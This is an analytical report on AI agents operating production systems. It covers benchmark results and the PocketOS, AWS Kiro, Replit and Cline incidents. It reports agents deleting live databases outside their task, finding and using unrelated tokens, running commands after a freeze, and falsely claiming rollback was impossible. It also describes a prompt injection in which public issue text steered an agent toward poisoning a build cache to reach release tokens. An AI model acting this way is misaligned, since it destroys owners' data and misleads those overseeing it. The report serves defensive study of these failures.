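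Keep-agent was also the only method that took any fault through correlation, location and repair. It did so three times in six runs.

As faults accumulated, the agents filed many more reports but did little more to fix the system. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, filed 3.9 reports per turn early in the run and 35.5 later. ORBIT's reports rose from 13.3 per turn to 152.2. With Kimi K2.5, no method averaged more than 5.3 attempted changes per turn at any point, and in the last ten minutes only RAG and Keep-agent still averaged at least one. An owner who followed the run through the agents' reports would have seen activity increase sharply while the faults went unrepaired.

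Many actions targeted the right service but failed to fix it. Of the 46 actions that ReAct carried out with Kimi K2.5, 44 targeted a service with an active fault, but the agent never repaired the fault. For instance, it might restart a program when only going back to an older version would have worked.

### Worse than doing nothing

Tian and colleagues also measured what the simulated customers experienced. They counted the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then divided that number by the number from a run with the same faults in which nobody intervened. If there are 300 such requests with an agent and 240 without one, the result is 125%, which means the customers would have been better off without the agent.

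With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents did worse than no action (100%), and RAG reached 150.5%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only ReAct did worse, at 100.8%. Runbook was at 111%, so a fixed rule can also hurt customers when it restarts or rolls back the wrong thing.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. ORBIT never changed anything, so its result should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem, another agent, took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, yet its result was 124.3%. Either those five actions did a lot of damage, or the measure varies by 20 points or more from run to run. RAG probably did cause harm, because 47% of its 68 actions hit no active fault, but how much is uncertain.

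### Two wrong image tags

Two of the runs contained the same type of fault, a bad image tag. An image is a packaged program, and the tag is the label Kubernetes uses to find it when deploying a service. With a bad tag, Kubernetes cannot start the right program, and the fix is to roll back to the previous deployment.

In the Online Boutique run, slow deployments had stretched the schedule, and the bad tag hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, named the service and the cause, and rolled the service back at minute 65. Checkout recovered by minute 70 and stayed healthy until the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72.

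Claude Code's bad tag was on Astronomy Shop. As in all these runs, the agent used one of the two test models, not one of Anthropic's. It too identified the affected service, but then made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a patch that the safety layer rejected. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52. The benchmark withdrew the fault at minute 54, before the repair had taken effect, so the attempt counted as a failure.

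On a real site, nobody would have withdrawn the fault, and Claude Code's rollback would probably have ended the outage a few minutes later. Some of the failures behind the low repair rates were therefore late repairs, though in many cases the agent never repaired the fault at all. A fault in SRE-Marathon lasts at most 12 minutes, which is a severe limit. In SREGym, the average time to repair ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes depending on the agent and model, with timed-out runs counted as 30 minutes.

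### The same agent with less to do

Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on much lighter schedules, with five or ten faults that stayed in place until the end of the run.

| Schedule | Correlated | Repaired | Correlated, located and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults (6 runs) | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 faults (6 runs) | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 faults (3 runs) | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

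Under pressure, the agent still sorted alerts almost as well, but it nearly stopped making repairs. It is unclear from the table how much of this is due to the number of faults, because the short runs also differed in how long each fault lasted and how often the agent took a turn. Tian and colleagues therefore present the contrast as qualitative.

Even with five faults, only five of 30 (16.7%) went through all three steps. The agent repaired 15 of the 30, but for ten of those it had not both grouped and located the fault correctly. Some of its diagnoses may have described the right cause in unexpected terms, which counts as wrong. But SREGym, which grades diagnoses more leniently, also reports many repairs without a correct diagnosis. An owner can accept such a repair during an outage, but the cause may still be there afterwards, with no record of what it was.

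### How far the results carry over to a real site

Sixty faults in an hour is a stress test. At one incident a month, the booking site would take five years to have that many, so the 2.4% doesn't predict what an agent would repair there. The runs with five faults are closer to ordinary conditions. But overlapping faults do occur on small sites, and an agent can cause the overlap itself. If it misdiagnoses a slow page and loosens the wrong setting, the site has two faults and the alerts no longer point to one cause.

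The scores also depend on chance. Each method ran only once per application and model, and when Tian and colleagues tested ReAct on three different fault schedules for Astronomy Shop, it scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3. Giving every method the same schedule makes the comparison fairer, but a gap of a few points could still disappear under a different schedule. The finding that agents repaired almost no faults is more reliable, since it held for both models and for all three schedules, on which ReAct repaired at most 5.1% of the faults.

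The weakest point is the choice of models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which was the most capable available. Tian and colleagues kept every run below $8 because real teams handle large volumes of alerts. No results for stronger models on SRE-Marathon seem to have appeared by November 2026.

Stronger models have raised the top score on ITBench-AA, a test of diagnosis that presents incidents separately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched the test with IBM in May. Agents have to find the root causes of Kubernetes incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch with 47%. On a later leaderboard from the company, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, and GPT-6 Astra is not among the top three, although it takes the fewest turns per task. Faster and better diagnosis should help an agent in SRE-Marathon, where turns are short. But ITBench-AA doesn't test repair,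 which agents in SRE-Marathon had the most trouble with.

An agent can also score well on a diagnosis leaderboard by naming the right service for poor reasons. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 recorded investigations and found that agents had more trouble reconstructing how a failure spread between services than identifying which services it reached. In one investigation, the agent reached the faulty service but did not look at its metrics, and blamed the service where the symptoms had appeared. When Lu and colleagues added checks that tie the agent's conclusions to evidence, the share of correctly located faults rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and data. The fixed structure around a model may therefore matter as much as the model, which is consistent with Keep-agent's lead over RAG.

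### What counts as evidence for write authority

All these results come from demonstration systems. Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for an operating agent by the setting in which somebody tested it:

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept without a test | Only that the design is feasible | None in the audit, which excludes such proposals |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | How systems compare, but not how they cope with natural failures | Stratus |
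| E2 | A replay of past production incidents | Performance on a realistic mix of incidents, judged with hindsight | A model that suggests causes for more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | A deployment or a user study | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved | Nissist |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether services recover better, and what side effects occur | Narya |

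The grade describes the test setting, not the result. SRE-Marathon would count as E1, so neither its poor scores nor SREGym's good ones are proof of how agents would perform in production. The grade also applies only to the part tested. If a company deploys a tool that collects telemetry for a model, but tests the model's diagnoses on old data, the diagnoses do not count as E3.

Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice or analyse the data they receive. Six choose their own queries but cannot change anything. The remaining two, Nissist and Stratus, can change a service within fixed limits without a person's approval. None works at the intermediate level, where a person approves each change before the system makes it.

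Nissist works from engineers' troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its software supports and hands the rest to the engineer on call. Its evidence is rated E3 and comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The study did not examine rollbacks or compare outcomes in production.

The agent Stratus has the best repair rate in SREGym. Its designers guarantee that its repairs will not leave the system worse off, provided that nothing else writes to the system at the same time, every action has a faithful undo, and the risk of each action stays within bounds. The booking site would often break these conditions. An engineer may deploy a change during the repair, and no undo can recall a confirmation email already sent to a guest. Stratus has so far been tested only on benchmarks, so it stands at E1.

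Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice and investigation. The audit does not cover Google's AI Operator, and its thousands of incidents would not raise it above E3 either, because Google has not published a comparison of outcomes with and without it.

Zhao and colleagues found E4 evidence for only one system in the wider literature. That system, Narya, predicts virtual machine failures and responds with one of a few preventive measures. Its operators compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. Narya predates today's kind of agent. The comparison was feasible because Narya had few possible actions, each with a measurable result, so its operators could test them on live machines at acceptable risk.

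The booking site has too few incidents to run such a comparison of its own.

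## Live systems deleted by agents: PocketOS and AWS Cost Explorer

A company with too few incidents of its own to test an agent can still learn from accidents elsewhere. PocketOS, a small software company, closely resembles the booking site. Rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use its software to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, and nobody had asked it to operate the live system. It found a token in a file that gave it write access to production.

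### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

There are two first-hand accounts, both by writers with something to defend. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when his recent data was still missing. Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

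According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove customers' web addresses with Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent Railway's API one request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest backup he could still restore was three months old.

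Railway confirms the token, the request and the immediate deletion, but disputes Crane's account of the token's powers and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one had the widest scope available. Crane believed the recent backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery.

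A person could have made the same mistake, and a Railway customer apparently had eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one with the same API command the agent used, and it turned out to hold the production data. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's support staff therefore knew about the hazard before the agent's deletion.

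### The date, the outage and the recovered data

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though news reports disagree about the date. In an article published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, treats the day Crane published his article as the day of the incident.

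OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. The figure probably comes from Crane, who wrote that 30 hours had passed and Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, though with large gaps in their records. The service was therefore down for less than 30 hours, but nobody has published exactly how long.

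Leib reports that the recent data came back on Sunday, which means it was missing for about 31 to 60 hours. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's announcement with Monday's date, possibly because of a difference in time zones. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact on Sunday. Crane had reported the deletion publicly within ten minutes, so he spent nearly all of the delay waiting for someone at Railway who could find and restore the surviving copy.

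During the wait, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in the previous three months were still paying through Stripe, the payment provider, but had no account in the restored database.

Abdelwahab says "all their data" was recovered, and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery but gave no count of records. The summary's "significant data loss" was accurate on Saturday but out of date by Sunday. The recovery may not have been complete, because neither side has said how old the recovered copy was, and a copy made on Thursday night would lack Friday's bookings. Any bookings that customers entered over the weekend also had to be merged with the recovered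 ones.

The forum reply to the customer who lost a volume on 13 April did not mention off-site copies. Crane's article had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month, according to Leib. The earlier data may have been harder to recover, or the employee who replied may not have known that the copies existed. Either way, an owner should not count on a backup that only the provider can see and restore.

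### What each missing barrier would have changed

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway. An account token gives access to everything the owner has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, which can be narrowed to one environment. OAuth lets a user grant selected permissions to an outside application. Crane's token was an account token, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to give them too much access.

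Crane needed a token that could change web addresses and do nothing else. A token limited to staging could not have touched the production volume, but a token for managing customers' web addresses probably has to work in production. A project token for production would have protected Crane's other projects but left this database exposed, because none of the first three kinds of token is limited to particular operations. His complaint holds up on limiting operations, although he was wrong that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all.

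With such a token, the API would have refused the deletion. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents admitted failure most often when the fault was "permission denied". But this agent had already searched for a token once and might have searched for another, so limiting one token does little good while a more powerful one is in a nearby file.

Railway separates staging from production so that an action in one does not affect the other, but the account token was valid in both. The request named a volume but no environment, so the API could not detect that a caller working in staging was deleting a production volume. If the API had also required the environment's name, a request for "staging" with a production volume's ID would have failed. Keeping production in a different account, with no credential for it on the developer's machine, would have stopped the agent even if it had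 correctly identified the volume.

**Delayed deletion.** Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, and a Railway employee told the earlier customer that the company also emails a link to restore them. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes. If the API had worked like the dashboard, he could have undone the deletion himself, with only a short outage on a Friday afternoon. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

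The delay works well when someone notices the deletion quickly. But a volume deleted on Friday afternoon is permanently gone by Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes at weekends, or that deletes an archive it reads once a month, might notice too late to recover it.

**Backups under separate control.** According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups help when a program corrupts some records, but not when the whole volume is lost. If PocketOS had copied its database every night to a different provider, under a credential that was not on that machine, Crane could have restored Thursday night's copy and lost less than a day of bookings. This would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have allowed recovery whatever the cause, including a fire or a thief with the owner's password. Railway's off-site copies eventually made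 recovery possible, but Crane could not use them without Railway's help.

At PocketOS, token scope, separate environments and backups were less independent barriers than they appeared. A single token had authority over both environments, and deleting the volume also removed the backups Crane could see. If each barrier failed once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. When one credential can bypass all three, the chance that they fail together is roughly the chance that an agent misuses that credential.

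Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, for example by text message. Typing "DELETE" into a box would not be enough, because an agent that can send a delete request can also do that. A pipeline that removes temporary test databases all day could not wait for text messages, so an owner would have to reserve this check for production.

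Railway now directs agents to a new connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The fixed tools limit what an agent can do through that connection, much as Google's gateway limits AI Operator, but an agent that can run commands and read files may still find an old token and call the API directly. The PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's protections this way. The change to the API is more valuable because it applies to every caller.

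### The agent's "confession"

PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands. Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. It quoted the rule and said that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane published this as a confession, and much of the press coverage repeated it.

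The agent's reply is better evidence of what happened than of why. Anyone with the session's log can check whether the agent looked up the volume's environment and whether a person asked for the deletion, but can't confirm from it what the agent "assumed". A language model asked to explain its actions generates new text from the conversation so far, which by then included the rules, the command, the result and presumably messages from an upset owner. It can produce a plausible explanation from that material whether or not the explanation describes the process that led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot.

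Bayes' rule shows how little the confession can settle. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the agent believed the deletion would stay within staging, $H_2$ the hypothesis that it never took the environments into account, and $C$ the confession:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid C)}{P(H_2 \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid H_1)}{P(C \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

As an invented example, suppose an agent questioned in this way would write such a confession 90% of the time if $H_1$ were true and 80% if $H_2$ were true. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of $H_1$ from 50% to only 53%. The confession helps distinguish between the hypotheses only to the extent that the agent would have been less likely to write it under the other one.

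Another reason for caution is that the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a code repository, and does not mention databases or volumes. A sensible engineer would extend the rule to them, and the agent did so afterwards, but nothing in the confession shows that it connected the rule with the volume before it acted.

The log would be more informative, especially the files the agent opened and the text it produced before the request. Repeating the task in a copy of the system would be better still. If the agent deleted the volume in 12 of 50 repetitions, but in none when the task description identified the production volume, that would be evidence that the missing information was a cause. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test.

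Crane concludes that instructions to a model are advice and that enforcement has to be in the API and the tokens. This conclusion does not depend on the agent's motives. He cites an earlier case from December 2025, when a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

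### Cost Explorer: two accounts of one interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. According to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

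Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

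| Point | Financial Times | Amazon | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | Does not deny this in its reply | No |
| What made it possible | Engineers let Kiro make changes | A role had too many permissions | No |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Only over the adjective |
| Extent | One customer-facing system, under a headline about AWS as a whole | One service in one of 39 regions, and no enquiries from customers | The headline exaggerates |
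| A second incident | At least two outages involved AI tools | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" | Partly |

The word "brief" comes from an AWS spokesperson's email to Reuters, which The Standard quotes. The conflict over the second incident is smaller than it looks. A later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, repeats Amazon's earlier statement that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something did happen. Amazon's two statements are consistent if the trouble stayed inside the company, though "entirely false" would then be an overstatement.

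The two accounts of the December incident fit together. An engineer's role had more permissions than anybody intended. Kiro used that role and inherited its permissions, just as the agent at PocketOS inherited whatever access the developer's files provided. Kiro then chose to delete the environment, and nothing stopped it. The deletion would have failed if the role had been configured correctly, and the service would probably have stayed up if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Both the permissions and the choice were necessary, so "not AI" is wrong if it means that the agent's decision made no difference.

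Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an owner who is deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how often each would do it. If $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ the probability that whoever does a task chooses a destructive step, and $q$ the probability that the permissions allow that step, the expected number of such incidents is

$$N \times p \times q$$

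Suppose permissions are too broad in 5% of 10,000 tasks. If engineers choose a destructive step once in 10,000 tasks, the company should expect 0.05 incidents. If an agent does so once in 1,000, it should expect 0.5. An agent also tends to get through more tasks, which raises the expected number further. Amazon's reply concerns how often permissions are too broad, while the Financial Times story concerns how often the agent chooses a destructive step. Nobody has published that second rate for Kiro or for Amazon's engineers. Reducing overly broad permissions is still the better remedy, because it works without knowing that rate and also protects against destructive steps by people.

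Kiro's default authorisation request offers less protection than it seems to, because the person who answers it is usually the one who set the task and wants it finished. Neither side has said whether the engineer saw or approved the deletion. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A colleague can now catch a role that is too broad before an agent uses it, but the review can't stop the agent from later making a bad choice with access the colleague approved.

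### Amazon's retail outages and the senior sign-off

Amazon's online shop also had a series of failures in early 2026, which renewed the argument about AI. In March, the website and app were down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, citing the Financial Times.

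A briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". In public, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was a user error which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting.

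The note shows that someone senior at Amazon suspected a link, but it does not identify the incidents or show how many of the outages AI caused. Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day, and Amazon had eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Amazon disputes this explanation as well. To separate the two, one would need to compare the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes made by the same teams in the same weeks, and Amazon has not published such figures.

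Roytburg's report also describes a different danger from the one at PocketOS. An AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki, and the shop went down. If an engineer acted on that advice, "user error" is true in the same limited sense as in the Cost Explorer case, and the agent would not have needed write access, because the engineer had it. An outdated page of instructions in the booking site's repository is therefore a risk even if the agent can only read.

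Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The peer review at AWS governs access to production, whereas this retail rule requires someone to examine the change itself. The reviewer could therefore catch a harmless-looking edit that breaks the checkout, if they understand it and have time to read it. The rule does not cover senior engineers' own changes, and it becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more code. Amazon has released no results showing whether it reduced the outages.

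### What made recovery possible elsewhere

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had already declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent could still write to the database, so the freeze was evidently an instruction, not a restriction on its permissions.

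The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that the data was gone. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The agent was wrong about the rollback, and luckily it had not damaged the means of recovery. An owner who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database from scratch. This is also a second reason to distrust an agent's account of its own accident, and in this case anybody could have tested the false statement.

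*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions two more patterns without naming the companies. In one, an agent deleted a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, along with its snapshots, which are stored copies of the whole database. This is the same failure as at PocketOS, but with a much larger cloud provider. Having a cloud company manage the backups does not separate them from the database if the same credential can delete both.

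In the other case, an agent responded to a warning about the database's structure by deleting 87 tables. A delay like Railway's would not have helped, because it protects the volume, and deleting tables leaves the volume in place. The command goes straight to the database under an ordinary database login, without passing through the cloud provider's API. On the booking site, the pipeline has such a login so that it can add the discount column. Madden, who writes for a company that sells database tools, calls these "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Like Amazon's "user error", that description identifies where a repair is easiest, but not how often agents make such choices.

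To protect the booking site against both patterns, the company can have a nightly job copy the database to storage in a second account. The job's credential can add copies but not change or delete them, and neither the agent nor the pipeline has any other credential for that account. The owner keeps the account's password off the machines where agents work. If an agent deleted the tables, the volume and the provider's snapshots, the company would lose at most a day of bookings, as long as the copies can be restored, which only a restore drill can confirm.

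## AI in the build pipeline: the Cline compromise and tests that pass wrongly

A separate backup protects the booking site's records but not its guests, because the build pipeline determines what code runs when a guest opens the payment page. Agents can now take part in every stage of that pipeline. An agent can read a new issue (a bug report or request filed with a software project) and sort it by subject and urgency. It can write a fix, propose it as a pull request, run the tests and study the errors if they fail. If the owner allows it, the agent then merges the fix into the main version of the code, and the pipeline publishes the result. In an unattended pipeline, no person reads the change before it is published.

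Publishing requires secrets, such as the booking site's deployment key. Anyone who gets that key can add a few lines to the payment page and copy card numbers as guests type them. Software that people install on their own machines carries a larger risk, because an update runs with each user's permissions and many users install updates automatically. At the other end of the pipeline, an agent that sorts issues has to read text from strangers. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a weakness that gave people who wrote such text a way to reach its publishing secrets.

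### From a public issue to the release tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job, called a workflow, on GitHub, where they keep their code. Whenever someone opened an issue, the job started Anthropic's Claude to analyse the issue and reply. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the job, and Claude could run commands on the machine that executed it.

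A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. A prompt injection is text that a stranger writes so that the model will follow it as an instruction. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes trying this on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude followed the planted text in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made.

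The agent's permissions looked modest. It could read the repository and write on issues, but it could not change the code and held no publishing token. However, its issue-sorting job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A build cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Anyone who controlled the issue-sorting job could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would run them with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the registries that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher or a package, not to test versions.

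Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release. This check was part of Cline's own release process, so someone with a stolen token can bypass it by sending a package straight to the registry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan makes three more attempts and receives only a ticket number |
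| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release job fails in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline tokens, and he forwards the warning |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
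| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses an old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 UTC | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as one that nobody should use |

Cline's reply of 11 February was wrong. The team had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. To verify the replacement, they checked npm's token page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. This was a silent failure of access, because a stranger could publish under Cline's name for eight days while that page looked normal. The team also compared all 41 published npm versions with the source code and correctly found nothing unauthorised, but this comparison could not show whether a thief still had a working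 token. Trying the old token would have shown that at once, and Rizwan writes that Cline now tests the credential itself.

The thief probably got in through the issue-sorting agent, but neither first-hand account identifies the issue that started the theft. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route but says he cannot be sure. The Hacker News (2026) is less careful and reports his attack sequence as "exactly what happened". The suspicious failures in the nightly job are consistent with that sequence, but also with the thief reaching the same cache another way.

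### 4,000 downloads in eight hours

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in its version number and one added line, which installed OpenClaw along with Cline. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. The main program file was byte-for-byte identical to the old one, so Cline worked as usual.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the package, but the number of people affected is unknown because automated builds download packages too. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Likhith, who writes for the security company StepSecurity, warns that OpenClaw can give an attacker lasting access to a machine through a background service. But a researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the installation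 did not set up or start that service, and judged the impact low. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also rates the severity as low. However, the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords instead.

StepSecurity sells a monitor for package releases, and Likhith writes that it flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes. Two of the warning signs were unrelated to OpenClaw. The release came from an ordinary user account instead of Cline's pipeline, and it lacked the signed record that had linked each earlier package to its source code. Cline released the clean version 7 hours and 43 minutes after the flag. Rizwan does not say who alerted the team. The unauthorised release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, when an alert is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. If downloads arrived at a steady rate of about 500 an hour, withdrawing the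 package after 14 minutes would have limited them to roughly 115.

A signed record proves where a package was built, but not that nobody tampered with the build. If the thief had published from inside the compromised nightly job, the record might have looked normal.

Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new package versions. StepSecurity offers a check that rejects any version less than two days old, a delay long enough to have avoided the compromised Cline release. The booking site's pipeline also installs outside packages, so its owner could adopt the same rule, with an exception for urgent security patches.

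Cline has removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and no longer uses the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. npm now verifies the pipeline's identity at each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Earlier releases had apparently used this method already, but it gave little protection because npm still accepted the old token.

### An agent that can only ask

GitHub has since built a product around a stricter separation. GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview since 11 June 2026, lets an owner describe a task in plain language and compiles the description into a fixed sequence of jobs. GitHub (2026) suggests it for sorting issues, analysing failed builds and updating documentation. Its documentation, mainly the GitHub product page and GitHub's *Security Architecture*, describes this sequence:

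1. A filter removes text from people whom the project does not trust enough. In public repositories, the default setting admits only text from owners, members and collaborators.
2. The agent works in an isolated container, with read-only access to the repository and network access only to approved addresses. A separate program holds the tokens, so the agent never sees them.
3. If the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it writes the request to a file.
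4. Once the agent has finished, a separate job without write permission examines the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, it normally stops the run before anything changes.
5. Another job carries out the approved requests. It can perform only the kinds of action that the owner declared in advance, and it has only the permissions those actions need.

On its product page, GitHub calls an agent dangerous when it has private data, untrusted content and outbound access at once. An owner applying this test could easily have missed the danger in Cline's agent. The agent read untrusted issues and could reach the internet, but Cline had not given it the publishing tokens, which were accessible only through the shared cache. An owner therefore has to apply the test to everything the agent's job can influence, as well as to the agent's listed permissions.

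GitHub has also restricted the cache itself, as described in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Jobs started by untrusted events, such as someone opening an issue, can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. Agents in the new product can store notes between runs, and under a similar rule in GitHub's *Cache Memory*, a run that accepts only trusted text cannot read notes from a less trusted run. If threat detection is on, GitHub saves the notes only after they pass the check.

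The default filter is awkward for sorting the public's issues, the task that led to the Cline compromise. An agent doing this has to read what strangers write, so the owner must either loosen the filter or have a trusted person approve issues one by one. The booking site has the same problem if an agent reads messages from its contact form. With a loose filter, protection depends on the later steps, and a language model does the examination in step 4. GitHub runs it on the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt, so a text that misleads one may also mislead the other. Owners can add scanners that follow fixed rules. *Security Architecture* does not report how many attacks the examination misses.

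An owner can also give the agent back much of the authority that this design removes. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the declared actions can include merging pull requests automatically. If the booking site's pipeline deploys every merge, an agent with read-only access can then change the live site without anybody's approval. According to *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, GitHub protects certain files by default when an agent proposes code, but the pricing code has to stay editable if the agent is to work on prices. These barriers restrict who can change the site and how, but they leave it to the tests to check whether a new price is right.

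### A passing build with the wrong price

Failing tests catch many of the mistakes agents make, but a passing test shows only that the code gave the expected answer for the inputs tested. The faulty code changes in SRE-Marathon had passed their unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time.

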